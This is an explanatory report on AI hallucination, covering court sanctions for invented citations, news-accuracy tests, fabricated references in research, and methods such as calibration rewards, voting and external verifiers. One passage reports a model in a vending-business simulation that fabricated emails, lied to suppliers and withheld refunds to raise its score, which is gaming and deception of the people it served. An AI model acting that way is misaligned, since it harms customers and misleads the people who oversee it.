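His explanation for the decline is plausible, but greater care by writers could also have reduced the number of cases. If writers went from fixing 90% of faulty drafts to fixing 92%, that would account for the drop from 462 cases to 376. Courts have been pressing writers to take more care. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

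A fall in recorded cases could also hide a change in the kind of error. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors in US cases. Invented citations made up 53%, misdescribed cases 26% and false quotations 20%. On the research questions in HalluHard, the benchmark of cited answers, models misused genuine references more often than they gave faulty references. The fields differ, but part of the contrast probably arises because courts notice an invented case more easily than a misdescribed one.

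None of this gives the error rate of a legal research tool, which has to be measured by asking a fixed set of questions and grading every answer. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and coauthors, who tested leading AI tools sold to lawyers this way and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. Those tools retrieve real legal documents before they answer.

### From a false citation to a default judgment

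People can miss many chances to remove an error, as a New York case shows. On June 20, 2025, the lawyer for Affable Avenue asked a federal court to dismiss a trademark suit against the company. Of the 60 cases his brief cited, 14 did not exist. Judge Katherine Polk Failla reconstructs what happened next in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*.

Two days after the filing, a lawyer for another defendant emailed him a list of the errors. The list included at least 13 nonexistent cases and eight real ones that did not contain the words he had quoted. He blamed his loss of access to a paid research database, promised replacements without giving a date, and asked the other lawyer to check his new draft. The other lawyer refused and informed the judge on June 26.

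She ordered him to explain himself. His reply attributed a quotation to the 2023 decision in *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case of this kind, but the quotation came from a law firm's article about it. In August he submitted another brief, which cited a nonexistent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. He had meant a real case with a similar name, which both sides had already cited correctly, including him in a letter.

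Under oath, he said he had found cases through Google and then put the first brief through three rounds of AI review. He suspected that these reviews had introduced the false citations, and he admitted that he had never checked the citations himself. Failla found his account of the reviews incoherent and did not believe it. She concluded that AI had invented the cases and that he had failed to verify them.

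The case is therefore poor evidence about automated checking. If the reviews took place as he described, they either missed 14 invented cases or added some, and nobody can tell which. The human failure is clearer, since he had a list of his errors within two days and still filed two more documents with false citations.

In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against his client, who lost the case without a decision on its merits. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the citations, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). She reasoned that courts depend on lawyers to point out their opponents' false citations. Awards like this may encourage more lawyers to look for false citations, which would raise the number of recorded cases even if their actual number stayed the same.

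When the court in *Mata v. Avianca* questioned at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions. According to Charlotin's entry on the case, ChatGPT had also written these opinions, which contained more false citations.

### Questions about the news

The best-known test of ordinary chatbots on everyday subjects comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters. The EBU worked with the BBC and other members in 18 countries to test ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about news and current affairs. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 22 broadcasters took part, in 14 languages, and that professional journalists assessed the answers. They graded more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a guide to the errors by the EBU and BBC.

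In their main report, the EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of answers, including claims attributed to news organizations that had never made them. The Sofia Globe's *Study* reports that 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Including less serious problems raises the share of answers with at least one issue to 81%, according to ASIS International.

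The 45% figure covers more than hallucinations. An answer can be true and still name the wrong source, and the guide to errors also includes inappropriate tone and refusals to answer legitimate questions. The 20% figure is closer to a hallucination rate, but it includes outdated answers.

Even the journalists' 20% is hard to compare with the best rate on HalluHard, 30.2%, which is mostly a share of claims rather than of whole answers. If an answer contains ten claims and each has the same independent chance of a major error, a 20% rate per answer corresponds to about 2.2% per claim. But the journalists' figure covers only major problems, while HalluHard also counts minor ones.

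Gemini raised the averages a great deal, with significant issues in 76% of its answers and significant sourcing issues in 72%. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the corresponding figures for the other three were about 35% and 17%. A design fault in how Gemini cites its sources could therefore account for much of the headline result, and its developer could fix that fault without making the underlying model more accurate.

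The results also improved within a year. In an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant issues. ASIS International gives 37% as the comparable figure for the later study.

The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome because assistants compete with them for readers and can damage their reputations. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was pressing regulators to enforce existing laws and wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. Repeating the test with the same method would be useful because developers have since replaced the models behind the 2025 figures.

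### Invented references in research and consulting

References to papers that don't exist are easier to count than false statements, because a database search can usually show whether a paper exists. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched for such references in 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They published their audit in *The Lancet*, and The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes the results.

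The researchers treated a reference as fabricated if they could not find its title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. They found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. These appeared in 2,810 papers, about one paper in 880. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, and all 18 fitted the paper's narrow surgical subject.

The rate of fabricated references held at about four per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, began to climb in mid-2024, and reached 56.9 per 10,000 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Papers take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, so the timing fits the spread of ChatGPT. The researchers can't rule out other causes, such as more activity by paper mills, which are businesses that produce fake research for sale. The 2023 rate also shows that a few references were unfindable before the rise.

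A broader audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three preprint servers, which host papers before peer review. Its conservative estimate for 2025 alone was 146,932 hallucinated references, about 36 times as many as the Lancet audit found in more than three years. The preprint servers cover fields that adopted AI quickly, and Yin's figure is an estimate, whereas the Lancet audit counted individual references that failed a strict test. Topaz has called his own findings "conservative underestimates", according to *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). Because their figures differ so much, the two audits are better evidence that hallucinated references are increasing than of the exact size of the increase.

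Language models seem to have improved. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* summarizes an analysis that *Nature* reported in November 2026. Researchers took 50 well-known quirks of language models from papers published since late 2022 and tried the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had mostly disappeared, and the newest models almost never cited a nonexistent academic source. The analysis has not been peer reviewed, and its prompts were already public, so developers could have trained their models on them.

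This result is consistent with the audits. The number of invented references depends on how many people use AI to write papers and which models they use, as well as on how often the latest model errs. Topaz pointed out that many authors still use older models. If the use of AI triples while the average error rate falls by half, the number of errors rises by 50%. Papers written with today's models will also take months to appear in the databases.

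The improvement counts against one version of the claim that hallucination is structural. If inventing references followed directly from writing one token at a time, a new model that still writes that way should invent them about as often as an old one. The improvement fits better with the conjecture by Kalai and colleagues that invented references come from poorly fitting models, or with wider use of search.

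Consulting firms have published invented material too. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations*, covered one example that June, along with a warning from the company GPTZero that invented citations are becoming more common. GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text, so it profits from concern about such errors. Anyone can look up a reference that GPTZero calls fake, but its broader claims about how fast the problem is growing call for more caution because they depend on which documents it chooses to scan.

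Cases like this can't show what share of AI-related business failures results from hallucination. Calculating that share would require a representative sample of failed projects and a consistent way to assign causes, and public lists of incidents provide neither. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. That total depends on which incidents became public and when the editors added them, and companies have little reason to publicize a project they abandoned because its output was unreliable.

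### Who catches the errors

Most of the errors in these records were easy to detect with an outside source, but people didn't use one. The lawyer in the New York case could have searched for each citation at a bar association library, as he admitted he sometimes did. Authors can search for a title in Google Scholar.

Checking takes time and sometimes costs money. The lawyers in both New York cases said that they lacked full access to paid legal databases. Stanford CIS, an internet-law center, published an analysis of 114 US cases from Charlotin's database and found that 90% of the law firms involved were solo practices or small firms. This suggests that limited resources play a part, but we would need to know what share of all filings come from such firms to tell whether they are more prone to these errors.

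Courts have an advantage over journals because an opponent gains from finding a mistake. In the New York case, finding it took two days. Scientific papers have no such opponent, and at the time of the Lancet audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had received no response from their publishers. The others had been corrected or retracted, but Rock-Torcivia reports that none of the retractions was for fake references and none of the corrections dealt with them. The affected papers included 79 systematic reviews, which doctors use to write treatment guidelines. An analysis of papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, found that reviewers can't be relied on to catch fabricated citations, according to The Decoder.

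Experts and officials don't always check AI output either. In October 2026 a US appeals court removed a federal judge in Mississippi from a case after he issued an order containing a nonexistent appellate decision, invented excerpts from a law and statements by people who did not exist. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law clerk had used an AI tool. The judge said the draft should never have been filed and called the errors "clerical". The appeals court disagreed and also threw out his injunction.

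Once an invented source enters the public record, other systems can copy it. According to UNC Law Library, when the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of the fake cases to his decision as a warning, both Westlaw and Lexis imported its text and added links from its citations. Within days, they had replaced the text with an image. By June 2026, only one other court had cited the fake case, and it did so while disciplining a lawyer for the same offense. This error was unusually easy to contain because the case was already widely known to be fake. An invented reference in an ordinary paper comes with no warning, and both people and AI systems may later use it.

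These records are much less informative about which models need checking most. Of the 587 US cases involving lawyers that Vaquill AI counted, 466 do not identify the AI tool. Between 30 and 40 cases involved products designed for lawyers. Courts named ChatGPT most often, but that may only reflect how many people use it.

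## Systems designed to correct or avoid errors

A simple search would have exposed most of the invented references in court filings and journals. Developers can build this check into a system, so that it doesn't depend on a busy lawyer or reviewer. They can also train a model to give a confidence level with its answer, or run a model many times and compare the results. Each approach has had a notable success but fails under conditions that people can often identify in advance.

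### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong guess scores no worse than "I don't know". Vempala proposes that post-training should penalize errors more than "I don't know", with a confidence threshold that varies with the context. Kalai and colleagues also want benchmarks to penalize errors more than abstentions.

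How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the user. A lawyer who needs a citation should want a higher threshold than a novelist who needs ideas. One solution is to have the model state the probability that each answer is correct, so that people or software can decide which answers to ignore. Training must then reward the model for stating that probability accurately.

A scoring rule turns a stated probability *q* and an outcome *a* (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) into a penalty. The rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when *q* equals the true probability. The Brier score, (*q* − *a*)<sup>2</sup>, is proper, but the plain distance between *q* and *a* is not. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right:

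| Stated confidence | Expected Brier penalty | Expected penalty using plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier penalty is lowest at the accurate figure of 70%. With plain distance, the model does best by claiming to be certain.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with the usual reward for correctness minus the Brier score:

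$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

$$E[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The best choice of *q* is therefore *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*<sup>2</sup>. Since *p*<sup>2</sup> grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

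Some proper scoring rules would undermine this second incentive. The logarithmic rule penalizes a right answer by −ln *q* and a wrong one by −ln(1 − *q*). An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. The model would therefore get more reward by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can't exceed 1, a property that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls critical.

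Damani and colleagues' reward doesn't directly encourage abstention, because even a guess with a 1% chance of being correct has a slightly positive expected reward if the model states its confidence as 1%. Abstention requires a separate rule, such as having software withhold every answer with a stated confidence below 75%.

### What the calibration reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each depend on two paragraphs of evidence. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked evidence it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, maths and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap, across ten bands of confidence, between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

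| Reward used in training | Accuracy on similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy on the other six sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The usual reward made the model more accurate but left it very overconfident. The researchers measured a calibration error of 0.37, which is what a model would have if it always claimed to be certain and was right 63% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.46 for the other six sets, so the model seems to have claimed near certainty on almost every question. The calibration reward largely corrected this on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by about one point.

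A model that gave 62% confidence for every answer would have a calibration error close to zero, so an error of 0.03 does not show that the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures that separation. It was 0.69, compared with 0.50, the level of chance, for the model rewarded only for correctness. A threshold based on this confidence would still withhold many right answers and let many wrong ones through.

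Another drawback is the extra text. The model wrote an average of 249 tokens per question, including an analysis of its own uncertainty, while the model rewarded only for correctness wrote 92. Without the analysis, it wrote only 113 tokens and its calibration error was 0.09. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty, with no change to its training, lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the reward.

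The model did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Its error of 0.21 on the other six sets was about half the untrained model's but still large, and the model remained overconfident. In a separate experiment with maths problems, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. The reward also requires training questions with known answers, and at best it trains the model to give the probability that its answer is right.

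### How Gemini 4 came to abstain more

Google's Gemini models show that a developer can greatly increase abstention in a leading product. VICE's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* reported in December 2025 that Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91% on AA-Omniscience, although it was the most accurate model tested. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15% on the first version of that test. The rate covers only questions that a model fails to answer correctly, so better knowledge alone can't explain the drop, and Argon must abstain, or answer only in part, on a far larger share of those questions.

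Google's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes Argon's training too generally to identify the cause. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi calls the reported methods standard, including filtered data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and complains that trade secrecy keeps the details vague. Google may have penalized wrong answers more heavily than abstentions, or it may have fine-tuned Argon on examples of abstention. Longer reasoning may also have helped. Tom's Hardware France's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Argon used about 62,000 output tokens per task on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra.

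Abstaining on factual questions doesn't make a model truthful in other work. Andon Labs tested Argon on Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business and is scored on its final bank balance. According to the Russian article *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), Argon fabricated confirmation emails, lied to suppliers and refused refunds for defective goods. In one published chain of reasoning, it decided to ignore a customer's refund request because paying would lower its score.

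Unlike hallucinations, these falsehoods were probably not mistakes, so better calibration wouldn't have prevented them. They do illustrate a limit of the reward-based approach, because penalizing wrong answers to quiz questions doesn't discourage falsehoods in a task where they earn a higher score. Google says that its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, makes fewer unsupported claims and won't fabricate a result when it can't complete an action (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026). That would be closer to what Vending-Bench tests, but it is Google's own claim.

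### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers faced unreliable components long before language models. In "Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components" (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann described how to build a machine more reliable than its parts. The simplest method is to have three parts do the same job and take the majority result. If each part independently fails 1% of the time, at least two fail together only about 0.03% of the time.

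Because the component that takes the majority can also fail, von Neumann proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of parallel lines and restoring the majority value at every stage, so that no single component determined the result. The method works only if the individual parts are reliable enough and don't all fail together.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied redundancy to language models. They point out that bits in computers and networks get lost or flipped all the time, and that error correction lets people treat these machines as if they were exact. Their system, MAKER, counts votes from a language model with ordinary software on a conventional computer, which is already extremely reliable, so it avoids von Neumann's problem of an unreliable vote counter.

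They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 63 for six disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. Earlier work had found that leading reasoning models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero.

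MAKER splits the puzzle into single moves. For each move, it works as follows:

1. The software gives a fresh copy of the model a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The copy returns one move and the position that results from it.
3. The software discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format.
4. The software collects more responses until one of them has *k* more votes than any other, and then uses the winning position for the next move.

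No copy's input includes the long history of earlier moves. This removes the cause of self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors when its input contains its own mistakes.

### How a small lead produces high reliability

Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p*, that all wrong votes agree on a single alternative, and that the votes are independent. This is the worst case for a given *p*, because wrong votes split among several alternatives would be less likely to win. The chance that the right answer gets ahead by *k* first is

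$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

The formula can be proved by comparing sequences of votes. In any sequence where the right answer wins, it has received *k* more votes than the wrong one. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins. The original sequence's probability has *k* more factors of *p* and *k* fewer factors of 1 − *p*, so the original is (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so the odds in favor of the right answer are also (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> to 1.

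If each vote has a 99% chance *p* of being right, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 99, so each additional vote of lead multiplies by 99 the odds that the leading answer is correct. The chance of completing the whole puzzle is the chance of getting one move right, raised to the power of 1,048,575, the number of moves.

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
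| 1 (no comparison) | 1 in 100 | Effectively zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Effectively zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The extra reliability requires relatively little additional computation. The expected number of votes per move is about *k*/(2*p* − 1), or 3.06 for a lead of three and 4.08 for a lead of four. Raising the chance of success from 34% to 99% therefore takes about 4.3 million model calls instead of 3.2 million. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks need few additional votes per move.

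Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training. Its error rate was lower than in the table, on the order of one in 1,000 for responses of normal length, so a lead of three was enough. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

LeCun's formula is still correct for each copy of the model, because a chain of unchecked moves at these error rates would almost certainly fail. But it describes a system's reliability only if nothing removes errors between steps. MAKER removes errors by comparing the model's own outputs, without outside information about which move is right.

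Critics can fairly object that a few lines of code would solve the Towers of Hanoi without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they were testing reliable execution, and that a puzzle with known answers is convenient for this. That is reasonable, but the prompt also contained the complete strategy, so the experiment shows that voting can keep a model following a given strategy for a million steps but doesn't test whether the model could have found that strategy itself.

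### Shared errors and tasks that can't be split

Voting corrects a mistake only if most copies of the model don't make the same one. If a model is right about a step only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, the right answer is the first to lead by three votes 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten lowers this to 1.7%, so extra votes make the wrong result more likely.

A few such steps are enough to ruin a long task. Suppose that on one step in 100,000, all copies of the model confidently give the same wrong answer. A task with a million steps would contain about ten of these, and its chance of success would be about 0.005%, no matter how large a lead the software required. The average accuracy per step would still be excellent, so measuring it would not reveal the problem.

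Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors. In two separate runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move was wrong both times. The full task was less reassuring, since one move needed 18 rounds of voting. When they allowed long responses and repaired faulty formatting, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and in many of them the model went in circles. Discarding these responses, along with badly formatted ones, reduced the number of shared errors.

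That filter works because a model that is going wrong often writes too much about an easy move. It wouldn't catch a short, neat answer that the model has learned wrongly. The consistency check on SimpleQA also missed errors that the model had learned. Differently trained models voting together might share fewer errors, but models trained on similar text will probably still have some in common.

Voting also takes much more computation when a task can't be divided into small steps. If each copy has to produce *m* moves at a time, with accuracy *p* per move, its chance of getting the whole batch right is *p<sup>m</sup>*, and two copies rarely produce the same long sequence. The computation required grows in proportion to 1/*p*<sup>*m*−1</sup>. At 99% accuracy per move and with the same required lead in votes, batches of 100 moves take about 2.7 times as much computation as single moves, and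 batches of 1,000 take about 23,000 times as much.

Many useful tasks have no obvious division into steps with one right answer each. Two good legal briefs can use different arguments, so counting identical answers would reject both. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another language model could decide whether two answers mean the same thing, but its mistakes would affect the vote. Someone must also divide the task into steps, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could do this well by itself.

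Voting can work somewhat better when the model is calibrated. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each vote by the model's stated confidence. This was more accurate than a simple majority vote, but it still relies on the model being less confident when it is wrong.

### Critics outside the model

An external verifier can reject an answer even when every copy of the model produces it. Kambhampati and his colleagues proposed a general design for this in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). A language model suggests a plan, and a set of programs called critics check it against separate requirements. If a critic finds a fault, the software returns the critic's feedback to the model, which tries again. The system releases a plan only after every critic has accepted it.

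In this design, the model can also translate a plan into the format a critic needs, help a user state missing requirements, or help an expert write the rules a critic will apply. The critics alone decide whether a plan is acceptable. If they are correct and cover every requirement, any plan the system releases is also correct.

The design doesn't guarantee that the system will find a valid plan. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), which applied it to travel planning, limited the system to ten rounds. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of being valid, ten attempts would produce a valid plan about 97% of the time. With a 1% chance per attempt, the figure would be less than 10%. Useful feedback should improve these odds, but the model must still be able to produce a valid plan.

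The travel-planning project built its critics from the same constraints that the benchmark used to grade plans. This is a sensible way to test the design, but most real planning is harder. A traveler may have preferences that nobody has written down, such as a dislike of early flights, so a bad plan can still pass every critic.

A verifier's reliability also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a verifier accepts every valid answer and 1% of invalid ones. If 30% of a model's answers are valid, about 2% of the accepted answers will be wrong, but if only 1% are valid, about half will be. Hard problems, which the model rarely gets right, therefore need a much stricter verifier than easy ones. Letting the model try repeatedly also gives wrong answers more chances to be accepted.

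### Program tests and retrieved documents

Tests are the most widely used verifiers for software. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it can catch errors in code that looks correct. But it covers only those inputs, so a sorting program that deletes repeated numbers will pass every test that uses lists without repeats.

A model can write both a program and its tests, which saves time but can bring back the problem of shared errors. If the model misunderstands what the user wants, the program may do the wrong thing and still pass the tests. Tests that someone else wrote from the original requirements are better evidence, although that person may have misunderstood the requirements too.

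For factual claims, the outside source is usually a document. Software can retrieve documents before the model writes, as ordinary search-enabled chatbots often do, but the model can still misread or ignore them. Software can also compare each finished claim with a source and block unsupported claims, as the Licensing Oracle did with answers about American rivers.

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) includes separate tests of answers from memory, answers with web search and answers based on a supplied text. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives the scores of three models:

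| Model | From memory | With web search | From a supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

Hacks/Hackers takes the higher scores with search as evidence that search helps. This is plausible, but the tests with and without search use different questions, so the increases don't measure how much it helps. Comparing models within each test is more informative. The best and worst models were 46 percentage points apart when answering from memory but only 11 apart with search, which suggests that search makes up for much of what a model can't answer correctly from memory.

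All three models fell short on roughly 30% to 40% of the test with supplied texts, so access to the right document isn't enough. On HalluHard, GPT-5.2 still attached unsupported claims to real papers after it gained web search. A retrieval system also carries over any mistakes in its sources. It can at best check whether a claim agrees with a document, and checking whether the document is true requires further evidence.

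### Formal proof

Mathematics has the strictest verifiers. In a proof language such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a form that a computer can check. A small core program then verifies that each step follows from accepted axioms, definitions and earlier results. The check does not depend on how the author found the proof, so a system such as AlphaProof can keep trying until a proof passes.

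OpenAI's October 2026 release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

The two groups therefore need different kinds of review. An ordinary manuscript may have a gap in any paragraph, so a mathematician has to read the whole argument. This is slow, and 722 manuscripts would occupy many specialists. For a complete Lean proof, readers can leave the individual steps to the checker, but they need to confirm that the proof adds no assumptions and that the formal theorem matches the claim in the manuscript.

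No proof checker can establish that a formal statement matches what its author meant, because it has no access to that meaning. Consider the conjecture that infinitely many primes *p* have another prime at *p* + 2. A correct formal version says that for every number *n*, there is a *p* greater than *n* such that *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. A careless version might say that for every *n*, there is a *p* such that *if* *p* is a prime greater than *n*, then *p* + 2 is prime. Choosing *p* = 4 proves this trivial version, because 4 isn't prime and the condition doesn't apply. Lean would rightly accept the proof, but the original conjecture would remain open.

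These errors are easier to find than a gap in a long proof because the statement is usually much shorter. But a statement can depend on many definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change its meaning. If a model translates its own theorem into Lean, a person who understands both versions should compare them.

Formal verification takes a lot of work outside mathematics because someone first has to describe the problem exactly. Engineers can do this for some software, for example by stating that a sorting program must return the same items in order, but historians can't do it for the causes of a war. Formal proof can therefore make a system extremely reliable in some fields, but it doesn't help with most questions that people ask a chatbot.

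### Whether the correction belongs to the model

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati argues that a model in such a system only generates possible answers, which an outside verifier or an expert still has to check. On this view, the success of a proof system is no evidence that its language model can correct itself. He also dismisses gains from fine-tuning on planning tasks, because he says fine-tuning turns planning into approximate retrieval from memory.

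The objection is right about Lean and about travel-planning critics. Without the checker, the model's next proof would be no more trustworthy than before. The objection applies less well to MAKER, where every vote comes from the model and the surrounding software contains no information about which move is right. But MAKER's designers used ordinary code, rather than the model, to detect disagreement between answers and request more votes.

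Calibration rewards are harder to dismiss in this way. Training requires an answer key, but the trained model estimates its own reliability without one. The improvement carried over, at least partly, to six sets of questions outside its training, so it can't consist only of memorized answers. The model itself therefore has a limited ability to detect errors, although stating low confidence doesn't correct them.

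One reply to Kambhampati is that people depend on outside checks too. An accountant uses double-entry bookkeeping, a scientist uses instruments and reviewers, and a lawyer faces an opponent who looks for mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues make a related point about large projects such as the iPhone, which depends on a supply chain of hundreds of companies. No individual could carry out all of its steps without error. If people count as reliable only with such support, it seems unfair to require a language model to be reliable without it.

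The reply rebuts the claim that systems containing language models must be unreliable, but it is a weaker defense of the models themselves. People invented bookkeeping and peer review after noticing that they made mistakes, and they can devise a new check when the existing ones fail. In MAKER, LLM-Modulo and the calibration experiment, it was researchers who chose the steps, the critics and the rewards. Human institutions also benefit from people with different training and interests, whereas copies of one model share the same weights and many of the same errors.

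The boundary is becoming harder to draw, because an agent that writes software can write a test, run it and revise the program without being told to. The computer determines whether the test passes, but the model chooses what to test and how to respond to a failure. Researchers could measure how much of the correction comes from the model by giving it tools and an unfamiliar task without telling it to check its work. If it built suitable checks and acted on the results, it would be doing much of what people do when they rely on instruments. If it used only the checks that developers had set up, Kambhampati's description would still fit.

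## Whether models reason and revise beliefs rationally

An outside check usually tests one answer at a time, while theories of rationality set broader standards. One is coherence, which requires that a person's beliefs and preferences not contradict one another. Another, from Karl Popper, requires people to keep their claims open to criticism and drop those that fail.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. By those probabilities, 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and 50 cents is fair for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Buying both costs $1.20, but only one pays out, so the forecaster loses 20 cents either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, explain that any set of stated probabilities that breaks the basic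 rules of probability allows a Dutch book. Circular preferences can be exploited in a similar way. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money.

Beliefs can be coherent without being accurate. A person who gives a 99% chance that the Earth is flat and a 1% chance that it isn't, and adjusts every related belief to match, is coherent but wrong throughout.

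Popper's standard concerns what happens to beliefs over time. The coherent flat-earther fails it by dismissing every objection. A physicist who works with two contradictory theories is incoherent, but she meets the standard if she treats the contradiction as a problem to solve.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wrote sets of logically related questions about future events and asked a model each question separately. They then applied ten checks to the answers, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 and whether the answer stays the same when a question is reworded.

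They scored each violation by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the model. If the model gives an event probability *p* and its negation probability *q*, the score is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. It is about 0.01 for 50% and 60%, and the researchers chose that value as the threshold for failing a check. The forecaster who gave 70% and 50% would score about 0.043.

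OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of question pairs from forecasting websites and the rewording check on 56%. More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately, but this may only be because stronger models are better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy one check, the forecasts became more consistent on that check but did not reliably improve in accuracy or on other checks.

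A forecaster that answers 50% to every question shows why. It uses no information about the events, yet it passes seven of the ten checks. One of the three it fails, for instance, requires the chance that two events both happen to equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, and 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. On questions based on news articles, violations of these three checks were also the most closely correlated with inaccurate forecasts. The pattern was less clear on questions from forecasting websites, but it makes sense that a check is more informative if a forecaster with no information can't pass it.

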